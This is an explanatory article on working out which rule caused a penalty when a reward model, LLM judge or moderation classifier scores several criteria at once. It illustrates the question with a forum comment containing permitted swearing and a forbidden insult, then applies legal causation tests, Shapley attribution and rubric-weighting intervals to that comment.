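# Attributing a penalty to a single rule when a reward model or moderation classifier scores several things at once

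## How one score comes to mix several criteria

A scorer is an automated system that grades text or other output. The common kinds are reward models, LLM judges and moderation classifiers. A reward model gives a response a number, which developers use to train another model towards higher-scoring responses. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade outputs against written criteria. A moderation classifier decides whether content breaks a policy, and often attaches a category label such as "hate" or "harassment".

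A criterion is one stated rule or standard that the scorer should apply. Most scorers apply several criteria but return a single result. A penalty is a lower score than the output would otherwise have received, or a decision to flag or remove an output that would otherwise have been left alone.

It can be hard to work out what a penalty was for. Suppose a forum allows swearing but forbids demeaning people for their nationality, and a member posts a comment that does both. The demeaning remark is a forbidden feature because a stated criterion counts against it. The swearing is a permitted feature because the criteria allow it, so it should add nothing to the penalty. If a classifier removes the comment, the remark alone may have been enough to cause the removal, the swearing alone may have been enough, or it may have taken both.

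### How a reward model learns one number

Developers build a reward model out of comparisons. People see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer, and the model learns to give the preferred response the higher number. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid q) = \sigma\big(r(y_1, q) - r(y_2, q)\big)$$

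Here q is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, r is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen, and if they differ by 2, the response with the higher reward has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would change nothing. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure. In practice, scales differ between models. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, took ten open reward models and scored every token (a word or piece of a word) in each model's vocabulary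 as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The average score was about −30 in one model and about +17 in another. A score of −5 is therefore a penalty only relative to the score of a comparable response.

The formula also gives each response only one score. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* lists this among the model's assumptions, along with the assumption that it doesn't matter which annotator made the choice, and adds that such assumptions often fail in practice. Traditional reward models produce only this one score, but some newer ones score each quality separately.

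### How an LLM judge applies a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria, weighted or unweighted, given to a scorer. The term comes from education, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) adopts educators' distinction between levels of detail. With a holistic rubric, the scorer makes one overall judgment. With an analytic rubric, the scorer rates each dimension separately, and an atomic rubric further divides the dimensions into yes-or-no statements.

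A judge using a holistic rubric combines the criteria itself, and nobody can inspect how, while more detailed rubrics usually rely on a formula. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source framework in which the judge rules on each criterion in a separate call. For a yes-or-no criterion, a "met" verdict counts as 1 and "unmet" as 0. The program multiplies each verdict by the criterion's weight, adds up the results, divides by the total of the positive weights, and limits the score to between 0 and 1. Criteria with negative weights work as explicit penalties.

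### How a moderation classifier reaches a decision

Traditional classifiers learn from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe under some policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier is never given the policy itself. It has to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common.

OpenAI's free moderation service is of this type. According to OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, it returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, a yes-or-no flag for each category, and one overall flag. The guide's example is a frame from a war film, which is flagged for violence with a score of 0.86 but not for graphic violence, where it scores 0.38. The hate category covers nationality, so it would fit the demeaning remark on the forum. There is no category for profanity, so if swearing raises any score, it has to be the score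 for another category.

The gpt-oss-safeguard models follow a newer design, in which the model reads a written policy with each piece of content and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that the policy have separate sections for violating and safe content, and shows how to make the model return the identifier of the rule it applied. Policy writers also have to state which violation takes precedence when content breaks several rules. A prompt can include several policies, though OpenAI found that each additional one reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount.

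A threshold is the cut-off at which a classifier's score leads to an action. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the model estimates the probability that content violates the policy, and the developers tune the threshold on a validation set. They aim for a target level of precision (the share of flagged items that are real violations) and recall (the share of real violations that get flagged), or for the lowest cost of errors.

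### Mixing in the human labels

Criteria can become mixed at several stages, starting with the human labels and later inside the network, in the formula that combines criterion scores, and at the threshold. *From Weights to Words* (2026) observes that in choice data generally, two options typically differ in many ways at once. The choice alone is therefore rarely enough to tell which difference mattered. An annotator who sees a clean reply next to one that both swears and demeans a nationality will probably pick the clean one, and the dataset will record that choice without the reason for it.

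Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, tried to recover some of those reasons from seven preference datasets. They trained a small network to find recurring differences between paired responses, such as emoji use, and measured how well each difference predicted the choice, holding length constant. On Reddit, slang and informal language raised a response's chance of winning by about 7 points. Annotators for HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, tended to vote against informality and jokes. Movva and colleagues stress that these are correlations, which do not prove that informality caused anyone's choice. But a reward model can still learn from them, and one trained on HH-RLHF could mark down a casual tone that no safety rule mentions.

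Moderation labels can also mix several criteria. Perspective API, a Google service for scoring comments, has "toxicity" as its main score. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The forum comment could qualify because of its swearing, its contempt for a nationality, or both. The service offers separate scores for profanity and identity attack, but a developer who uses only the main score loses that separation. The service will close on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

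Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) complain in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* that test sets often blend criteria too. A model can agree with the blended label most of the time while applying the individual rules badly.

### Mixing inside the network

Separate labels would not fully solve this, because the network can still rely on anything that tends to accompany a violation. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that Bradley–Terry reward models pick up surface correlations because they learn from statistics over many similar examples, not from the criteria that matter for each example.

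Christian and colleagues found what looks like an example of one score mixing several criteria. In one small reward model, the lowest-scoring answers to the "greatest thing ever" question included profanities, slurs, words for violent crimes, and the word "blacks". They suggest this is because identity groups appear disproportionately often in the unsafe or rejected examples of the training data. If so, the swear word, the insult and the bare name of the nationality in the forum comment could each lower the score, and the final number would not separate their effects.

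OpenAI acknowledges a similar risk in its moderation model. In *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it warns of possible bias towards demographic terms, which it traces to training data. To counter this, the company wrote template sentences of the form "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with either a demographic group, to make a hateful example, or an object such as "black blanket", to make a safe one. This reduced the bias "to some degree".

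LLMs that follow plain-language instructions also mix criteria. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news comments that human raters had already labelled. Among comments the raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. The definition of toxicity does not forbid addressing someone, but Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic and the same sentence with "they" in place of "you" non-toxic.

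In a close parallel to the swearing case, Zhang and colleagues asked four LLMs to apply a criterion about offensive wording that expressly tolerates mild, joking or quoted swear words. The models often flagged such words anyway. On news comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the violations of this criterion, but only 63% of all its verdicts were correct, so most of its errors were false positives. The reference labels came from fixed rules applied to another LLM's ratings, with human checks on a sample, so some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

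An LLM judge that grades a whole rubric in one call can have a related problem, where its assessment of one quality affects its verdict on another. Rao and Callison-Burch call this criterion conflation, and their framework makes separate calls to reduce the risk.

### Mixing in the formula

Even if the scorer judges every criterion perfectly, the total alone may not show which one caused a penalty. In a weighted sum, two criteria with the same negative weight lower the total by the same amount.

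The cut-off at zero in the *Autorubric* formula removes more information. If a rubric's positive weights add up to 10, and a chatbot answer earns 5 of those points but triggers two 6-point penalties, the sum is −7 and the program reports 0. With only one of the penalties, the sum would be −1 and the program would still report 0, so someone who saw only the final score could not tell whether the answer had broken one rule or two.

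Other systems take a maximum. The model in *FlexGuard* (2026), which is for platforms with different levels of strictness, scores each category of harm separately and uses the highest score as the final one. Under that rule, swearing in the forum comment could raise the harassment score a lot without changing the final score, as long as the hate score stayed higher. If the harassment score rose above the hate score, it alone would set the result. A maximum does at least make the final score traceable to one category, if the system logs the category scores.

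### Mixing at the threshold

A threshold turns a score into a yes-or-no decision, so a permitted feature that barely changes the score can still determine the outcome. For example, a forum comment might contain a prohibited demeaning remark and some permitted swearing. If the remark brings the score to just below the threshold and the swearing pushes it over, the comment is removed. The record looks the same as it would if the remark alone had put the score well above the threshold.

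How often a scorer wrongly flags comments depends on its cut-off. Human raters called 7.6% of the comments in Yue and Vance's corpus toxic, while Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, flagged 57% of them at a cut-off probability of 0.5. A stricter cut-off reduces the number of wrong flags, but permitted features still affect which comments are flagged. When Yue and Vance limited each of seven LLMs to flagging as many comments as the human raters had, every model still flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as those with none.

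Thresholds can also become outdated when the model changes. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and warns in its guide that policies built on the category scores may need recalibration. After an upgrade, the same comment could get a different decision even if the rules and threshold stay the same.

### Three questions about a penalty

People who argue about a penalty often treat three separate questions as one: whether the penalty was correct, which rule the scorer reports, and which feature produced the score.

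A classifier can make the right decision and name the right rule even when most of the score comes from something else. For example, removing a forum comment that swears and demeans a nationality is correct, and the classifier may correctly label it "hate", but the swearing may still have produced most of the score. In that case the same classifier would probably let through the same insult in polite words and remove a comment that swears about the weather.

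A person can judge whether a penalty is correct by reading the rules and the comment, and can see which rule was named if the scorer gives one. Neither check shows which feature was responsible for the penalty. Movva and colleagues note that reward models can accurately predict which response a person will prefer without giving any insight into why. A written explanation from an LLM judge may be an after-the-fact rationalisation, so it helps less than it might seem to.

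Some commercial moderation services make the errors we would expect when a scorer relies on words that merely accompany a violation. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five of these services and found that they often relied on group identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. All five missed implicit hate speech, which uses coded language. They also flagged too much counter-speech (replies that challenge hate speech, often in similar words) and too many slurs that a group had reclaimed.

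Developers need to know which feature caused the penalty so they can fix the right problem. A reward model that marks down permitted swearing will train the next model to avoid it, whatever the written rules allow. Someone appealing the removal of a comment can cite the rule that permits swearing if the comment was removed for its swearing, but not if it was removed for the demeaning remark. Auditors need to know the cause because a good record on comments where swearing and insults occur together may not hold on comments where they occur separately.

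## What it means to say that one rule caused the penalty

When people say that a feature caused a penalty, they may mean that the penalty would not have happened without it, that the feature was enough on its own, or only that it pushed the score toward a penalty. Often all three are true, but one can be true without the others in a case like the forum comment, which swears (permitted) and demeans people for their nationality (forbidden).

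### Four scores and three thresholds

Suppose a moderation classifier gives the comment a score of 0.90. An auditor edits the comment to take out the swearing, the insult or both, and scores each version. The classifier flags anything that scores at or above its threshold. With some invented scores, the results at three possible thresholds are:

| Version of the comment | Score | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.60 |
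|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.05 | no flag | no flag | no flag |
| Swearing only | 0.30 | flag | no flag | no flag |
| Insult only | 0.45 | flag | flag | no flag |
| Both | 0.90 | flag | flag | flag |

An auditor can apply three tests to these results. The but-for test checks whether the penalty would disappear if one feature were removed and everything else stayed the same. The sufficiency test checks whether one feature would trigger the penalty without the other. The same-decision test checks whether the scorer would still give the penalty if every permitted feature were removed.

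At a threshold of 0.40, the insult alone accounts for the flag. Without the insult, the score falls to 0.30 and the comment stays up, so the insult is a but-for cause. Removing only the swearing halves the score to 0.45, which is still high enough for a flag. The insult is therefore also sufficient, and the flag passes the same-decision test.

At 0.60, the comment is flagged only if it contains both the insult and the swearing, so each is a but-for cause and neither is sufficient. The flag fails the same-decision test because the same insult in polite words scores 0.45 and stays up. This doesn't make the removal wrong, because the rules forbid the insult. But the classifier scores insults too low, and it flagged this one only because the comment also contained swearing.

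At 0.25, either feature is enough, so removing one of them changes nothing, which is called overdetermination. An auditor who tested one feature at a time would find no but-for cause and might conclude that the flag came from something else in the comment. The flag passes the same-decision test, but the classifier would also flag a comment that only swears about the weather.

Only the threshold differs between the three cases, so the claim that "the insult caused the flag" is incomplete without it. The auditor can use the four scores to work out the answer for any other threshold. Either feature is enough to trigger the flag at thresholds above 0.05 and up to 0.30, the insult alone accounts for it above 0.30 and up to 0.45, and the flag needs both above 0.45 and up to 0.90. A reward model has no threshold of its own, but when developers use it to pick the better of two responses, the other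 response's score works like one.

With only one permitted feature, the same-decision test is the but-for test applied to that feature, so the flag passes if the swearing is not a but-for cause. Testing features one at a time is not enough when several are permitted. Suppose another comment contains an insult, swearing and slang, and the threshold is 0.60. The full comment scores 0.90, the version without swearing 0.65, the version without slang 0.70, and the insult alone 0.45. Neither the swearing nor the slang is a but-for cause, but removing both removes the flag, so the auditor has to remove all the permitted features together.

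### Where the same-decision test comes from

The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's constitutional ruling in *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). Doyle, a teacher without tenure, told a radio station about a school memo on how teachers should dress. About a month later the school board decided not to rehire him. The superintendent's letter gave two examples of his lack of tact: the call to the radio station, and obscene gestures he had made to students in the cafeteria.

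The First Amendment protected the phone call but not the gestures. The trial court held that Doyle should get his job back because the call had played a "substantial part" in the board's decision. The Supreme Court disagreed, because under that rule a teacher whom the board would have dropped anyway could keep his job by doing something protected and controversial. The Court wanted the protected conduct to leave him neither better nor worse off.

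The justices set out a two-step test. The employee first has to show that the conduct was protected and was a "motivating factor" in the decision. The employer then has to show that it would probably have made the same decision without that conduct. The justices could not tell what the lower courts would have found under this test, so they sent the case back.

For the forum comment, the swearing corresponds to the phone call and the insult to the gestures. The swearing doubles the score from 0.45 to 0.90, which sounds like a substantial part. On the trial court's rule, the flag would therefore have to be removed, and a member could protect an insult by adding a swear word to it. On the Supreme Court's rule, the flag stands if the threshold is 0.40, because the insult alone scores enough to trigger it, but not if the threshold is 0.60. An auditor with access to the classifier can check this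 by rerunning it on the comment without the swearing, whereas a court can't rerun a board meeting without the phone call.

Lawyers call the employer's answer the same-decision defense, and it remains significant in free-speech cases, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mount Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle*. In Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins (1989), the Supreme Court applied a similar test to sex discrimination at work, but the Civil Rights Act of 1991 changed the rule. An employer now breaks the law if sex was a motivating factor at all, and proof of the same decision only limits the remedies. The distinction between liability and remedy is useful for audits too. A flag can be upheld on appeal because the insult alone was enough to trigger it, even though the weight the classifier gives to swearing is still a fault to fix.

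### When either feature would have been enough

At 0.25, the but-for test implies that neither feature caused the flag. This is an old problem in law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* illustrates it with two fires that join and burn down a house, when either alone would have destroyed it. Neither fire was necessary, so the but-for test implies that neither was a cause, a conclusion the law uniformly rejects.

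One repair is to describe the outcome in more detail, asking whether the house would have burned down at that exact time and in that exact way, or whether the comment would have scored exactly 0.90. Both features then count as causes, but so does a comma that moves the score by 0.001. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same objection, that with a detailed enough description, everything seems to cause everything else.

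The NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") is a better-known repair. The legal philosophers Hart and Honoré first described it, and Wright (1985) developed it in *Causation in Tort Law*. An event is a cause if it belongs to some set of events that all happened and were together enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without it. At 0.25, the swearing and the insult are each enough alone, so both are causes. At 0.40, the swearing is not a cause, because it isn't enough alone and the insult is enough without it.

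Halpern (2014) objects in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that the NESS test never defines "sufficient". If someone drinks poisoned tea and dies, it is unclear whether the poison and the drinking were sufficient, or whether the set should also include the fact that she wasn't immune and that nobody gave her an antidote. This is arguably less of a problem for classifiers than for the law, because a set of features is sufficient if the classifier flags a version that contains only those features. The auditor still has to decide what replaces the missing features.

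Halpern and Judea Pearl built their own definition on structural equations, which state how each variable depends on the others. Let S be 1 if the comment swears and 0 if not, let I do the same for the insult, and let F be 1 if the classifier flags the comment. The equations for the three thresholds are

$$F_{0.25} = \max(S, I), \qquad F_{0.40} = I, \qquad F_{0.60} = \min(S, I)$$

The first and last cases correspond to Halpern's example of a forest fire after a lightning strike and a dropped match. In one scenario, either is enough to start the fire, and in the other, the fire needs both. In the original definition, a feature is a cause if the outcome would depend on it under some change to the other variables, with restrictions on which changes count. At 0.25, the flag would depend on the swearing if the insult were absent, and on the insult if the swearing were absent, so each is a cause.

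Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, made the definition stricter. An actual cause now has to meet three conditions:

1. The cause and the outcome both happened.
2. The outcome would not have happened if the cause had been different, possibly while some other variables stay frozen at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the cause meets the first two conditions.

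At 0.25, removing the swearing does not lift the flag while the insult stays, and the modified definition, unlike the original, does not allow us to test the swearing in an imagined comment without the insult. Only removing both features lifts the flag, so the cause is the pair, and each feature is just part of it. At 0.60, each feature is a cause by itself. I think this makes the modified definition more useful for an audit, because the NESS test and the original definition list the same two causes at both 0.25 and 0.60, even though removing the swearing alone would lift the flag only at 0.60.

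The answer can also depend on which variables go into the model. Halpern discusses a case of Wright's in which two defendants discharge 15 and 13 units of effluent, and 14 units are enough to cause injury. If the first defendant could only discharge everything or nothing, the second is not a cause. If the first could have discharged 4 units, the second's 13 would have made the difference, so the original definition counts the second defendant as a cause. Insults also come in degrees. Suppose the threshold is 0.40 and a milder insult would score 0.20 alone and 0.55 with swearing. The original definition would count the swearing as a cause of the flag on the actual comment, because it would have made the difference if the insult had been milder. The modified definition avoids this by keeping to the actual insult.

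In a system with several stages, one feature can also trigger the penalty before another is checked. Suppose the forum runs an old word filter before the classifier, and the filter hasn't been updated since the rules began to allow swearing. The filter removes the comment for its swearing, so the classifier, which would have removed it for the insult, never runs. Philosophers call this preemption. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) tests its method on two basic patterns, preemption and overdetermination.

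In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. The but-for test again identifies no cause. On Halpern's modified definition, Suzy's throw is the cause, because the bottle would have survived without it if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit. In the same way, the swearing caused the comment's removal, because the classifier never acted. Yet the removal passes the same-decision test, since without the swearing the classifier would have removed the comment for the insult. The same-decision test shows whether a penalty would still have occurred, which does not always show what caused it.

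### Degrees of responsibility

All these definitions give a yes or a no. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a number, building on the original Halpern–Pearl definition. If a feature is a cause, its degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on it. If it is not a cause, the degree is 0. When a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. When the result is 6 to 5, each winning vote is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

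At a threshold of 0.25, removing the insult would make the flag depend on the swearing, and removing the swearing would make it depend on the insult. Because only one change is needed in each case, each feature has a degree of one half. The table shows this result alongside the other tests.

| Test | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | neither | insult | each |
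| Sufficient alone | each | insult | neither |
| Same decision without swearing | yes | yes | no |
| NESS cause | each | insult | each |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl cause | the pair | insult | each |
| Responsibility of swearing | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Responsibility of insult | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

The degrees add up to 2 at a threshold of 0.60, so they are not shares of a whole. They also ignore how much each feature adds to the score, so the swearing and the insult get equal degrees at a threshold of 0.25. Halpern calls the measure "admittedly a naive definition" and discusses alternatives, such as giving some variables more weight.

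Chockler and Halpern also average the degree of responsibility over the situations that a person considers possible, and call this the degree of blame. An auditor who doesn't know the threshold could do the same. If thresholds of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.60 are equally likely, the average degree of responsibility is 1/2 for the swearing and 5/6 for the insult. These averages reflect the auditor's uncertainty, though, and the result for any one of the three thresholds would be clearer.

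### Dividing the score

A different approach is to leave the flag aside and divide up the score. The two features together raise it from 0.05 to 0.90, so there is 0.85 to share out. Alone, the swearing adds 0.25 and the insult adds 0.40, which makes 0.65. The remaining 0.20 is the interaction, meaning the part that appears only when both features are present:

$$0.90 - 0.30 - 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.20$$

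The best-known way to share out the total is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes. If the swearing comes first, it adds 0.25, and if it comes after the insult, it adds 0.45. The shares are

$$\phi_{\text{swearing}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.30 - 0.05) + (0.90 - 0.45)\big] = 0.35$$

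$$\phi_{\text{insult}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.45 - 0.05) + (0.90 - 0.30)\big] = 0.50$$

and they add up to 0.85. Each share is the feature's effect alone plus half of the interaction. An exact calculation needs a score for every combination of features, so ten features would take 1,024 versions of the comment.

The equal split follows from Shapley's rule that features with identical roles get identical shares. Neither feature can produce the interaction without the other, so their roles in that part of the score are identical. The rule is reasonable, but nothing in the classifier requires it. Someone could argue that the insult was the violation and the swearing only aggravated it, so the whole interaction belongs to the swearing. The shares would then be 0.45 for the swearing and 0.40 for the insult, making the permitted feature the larger contributor. Giving the whole interaction to the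 insult makes the shares 0.25 and 0.60. The four scores are the same under every split, so we can't use them to determine which split is right.

The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. Many classifiers add up evidence internally and then use the logistic function to turn the total into a score between 0 and 1. If the swearing and the insult added up on that internal scale, the full comment would score about 0.87, and the interaction would be 0.17. Most of the 0.20 could therefore come from the curve of the logistic function and not from an extra effect of combining swearing with an insult. The but-for and same-decision tests don't depend on the scale, because the same versions get flagged as long as the threshold is converted along with the scores.

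Shares of the score also don't depend on the threshold. The swearing's share is 0.35 whether the threshold is 0.40, where the swearing makes no difference to the flag, or 0.60, where the flag depends on it. An auditor can instead apply the Shapley formula to the flag, counting a flag as 1 and no flag as 0. At 0.40 this correctly attributes the whole flag to the insult. But it gives each feature one half at both 0.25, where either feature alone would trigger the flag, and 0.60, where both are needed. The interaction distinguishes these cases because it is −1 at 0.25 and +1 at 0.60, so an audit that reports Shapley shares should report the interaction as well.

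### Choosing what to compare with

Each of these calculations needs a baseline, which is whatever replaces a removed feature. Lawyers face a similar choice when they apply the but-for test. If someone destroys a life preserver and a sailor drowns, the test requires us to imagine that the person hadn't destroyed it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this could mean many things. For example, we could imagine that heavy seas destroy it anyway.

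For the forum comment, the auditor could delete the insult or replace it with a neutral remark about the same nationality. Suppose the classifier reacts to the bare name of the nationality, as some scorers do. Replacing the insult rather than deleting it might then raise the score of the version with neither feature from 0.05 to 0.15, and the score of the version with only swearing from 0.30 to 0.42. At a threshold of 0.40, replacing the insult would no longer remove the flag, so the finding would change from "the insult alone" to "either was enough". The Shapley shares would become 0.36 for the swearing and 0.39 for the insult.

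The wording of the rule can help choose between baselines. The forum forbids demeaning people for their nationality but allows naming it, so the neutral remark is the better comparison. Deleting the whole remark mixes the effect of the insult with the effect of naming the nationality. Courts sometimes reason in a similar way. When a speeding train reaches a spot just as a tree falls there, they ask whether the speeding, rather than the driving, was necessary for the accident, because only the speeding was wrongful.

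Correlated features cause a further problem for methods that fill in a missing feature from data. One version of the Shapley method replaces an unknown feature with what usually accompanies the known ones. Consider a second classifier that ignores swearing and scores 0.85 with an insult and 0.05 without. Suppose half of all comments contain swearing, and insults occur in 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Learning that a comment contains swearing raises the expected score from 0.45 to 0.69, because an insult is now more likely. The swearing gets a share of 0.12, although the classifier never uses it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that this version of the method can give large shares to completely irrelevant features.

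The other common version varies each feature independently of the rest, and here it correctly attributes none of the penalty to the swearing. But it may create combinations of features that hardly ever occur in real comments, and a classifier's scores on those may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general limit on feature attribution methods, which assign each feature a number for its part in a model's output. The limit applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the numbers add up to the difference between the output and the average output at the baseline. It is linear if each feature's number depends only on that feature's term whenever the output is a sum of one-feature terms. SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, has both properties. So does Integrated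 Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the baseline to the input.

Suppose an auditor uses such shares to judge whether a model responds to a feature near a particular input. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a response when there is one, and specificity is the chance of reporting none when there is none. The theorem is that, in the worst case over the possible models,

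$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

That is no better than a coin flip. The proof shows that for any behaviour near the input and any share of the penalty, there is a model that has both. The shares also depend on how the model behaves at the baseline, far from the input, and a flexible model can change there without changing near the input.

Strictly, the proof is for features that vary over a range, and not for ones that are only present or absent. But a small version of the problem shows up in the forum example. These three classifiers all give the swearing a share of 0.35 and the insult a share of 0.50:

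| Classifier | Neither | Swearing only | Insult only | Both | Flag at threshold 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the original) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.90 | insult alone accounts for it |
| B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.90 | needs both |
| C | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.90 | either is enough |

A reader could tell which of the three findings was correct by looking at the four scores, but not from the shares and the threshold alone.

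The theorem requires a model flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere, which neural networks usually are. It doesn't show whether the methods fail on the networks that people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained small networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and compared each method's shares with what happened when they changed the features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. None of the datasets contained text, so the experiments don't show how often the methods would fail on a moderation classifier.

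Attribution is still useful in some cases despite these results. If the model is linear, all the methods recover its behaviour exactly. For very small changes, the gradient (the rate at which the output changes with a feature) is reliable. The results also don't rule out changing the input and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this method works if the model's output can't change too abruptly, though it can require many runs. In one of their examples, with ten features, about 20,000 runs detect a response more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. Testing every combination of two features that are each present or absent takes only four runs if the scorer gives the same result every time.

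### The four findings

An audit can classify a penalty by looking for minimal sufficient sets of features. A set is sufficient if the scorer gives the penalty to a version with only those features, and minimal if removing any one of them makes it insufficient. The NESS test is based on this idea, which leads to four possible findings. The examples use the four scores above, except that the second replaces the swearing with a forbidden threat that has the same effect on the score.

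| Finding | Minimal sufficient sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One rule | One set, with a single forbidden feature | Swearing and insult, threshold 0.40 |
| Several rules jointly | One set, with two or more features, all forbidden | Threat and insult, threshold 0.60 |
| Overdetermined | Two or more sets, at least one with only forbidden features | Swearing and insult, threshold 0.25 |
| Dependent on a permitted feature | Every set includes a permitted feature | Swearing and insult, threshold 0.60 |

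The sorting assumes that adding a feature never lowers the score. An apology can break this assumption by making an insult look milder, so it is safer to run the same-decision test directly as well. If the version with none of the listed features still gets the penalty, the auditor has missed something and needs to look for other features. If one remark breaks two rules, removing it will not show which rule the scorer applied. To find that out, the auditor has to keep the remark and change the rules.

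Some scorers give different results when run twice on the same text. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.40, the scorer flags the insult-only version in 70 of 100 runs. This would meet the Supreme Court's standard, which requires the employer to show that the same decision was more likely than not. An audit should still report the 70%, because the swearing may have decided the outcome in the other 30 runs.

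The right response depends on what caused the penalty. If one rule caused it and was applied correctly, nothing needs fixing. If several rules caused it jointly, the next step is to check whether the policy allows lesser breaches to add up to a penalty. If the policy instead makes each breach enough for removal, the scorer is too lenient on each one. If the penalty depends on a permitted feature, the member has grounds to complain about the scorer, even if the comment also broke a rule.

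Overdetermined penalties are the easiest to misreport. At a threshold of 0.25, the forum can truthfully tell the member that the insult was enough to get the comment removed. But if the member reposts the comment without the insult, it will score 0.30, and the classifier will flag it for the swearing.

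## Checking that the written criteria account for the overall verdict

An LLM judge working from a rubric often returns a score for each criterion as well as an overall verdict, and an auditor can learn from these records before editing or rescoring anything. If the rubric's text allows more than one verdict, the judge must have relied on some further premise, and the written criteria alone can't explain the penalty. If the text allows only one verdict, the judge may still have reached it some other way, so the auditor must also check whether the overall verdict follows the criterion scores.

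### When a rubric determines the verdict

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers to the question "How can I get to campus?" Response A mentions walking and the bus, with a note on cost. Response B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four yes-or-no criteria with no stated weights.

| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
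|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Total | | | A 0.70, B 0.30 | A 0.30, B 0.70 |

A wins by 0.40 under the first weighting and loses by 0.40 under the second. The rubric allows either, so a judge that marks B down is using a weighting the rubric doesn't specify.

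To state this generally, let $x_k$ be A's score on criterion k minus B's, and let $w_k$ be the weight of that criterion, with the weights adding up to 1. A's lead is the sum of $w_k x_k$. If W is the set of all weightings that the rubric allows, the possible leads run over the utility interval

$$\Big[\ \min_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k,\ \ \max_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k\ \Big]$$

A verdict for A has specification support if the whole interval lies above zero, and a verdict for B has support if the whole interval lies below zero. In the campus example, the interval runs from −0.40 to +0.40, so neither verdict has support. When the limits on the weights are simple inequalities, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds both ends of the interval.

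Rubric writers can narrow the interval by limiting the weights. Pan and colleagues tried this on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared chatbots on four criteria, one of them covering trust, ethics and safety. Take a response that is better on three criteria and worse on safety. If every weight must be between 0.20 and 0.40, its smallest possible lead is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so it wins under every allowed weighting. A judge that ruled against it "for safety" would contradict the rubric. If the safety weight may go up to 0.55, the smallest lead is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, so the safety fault could account for a loss.

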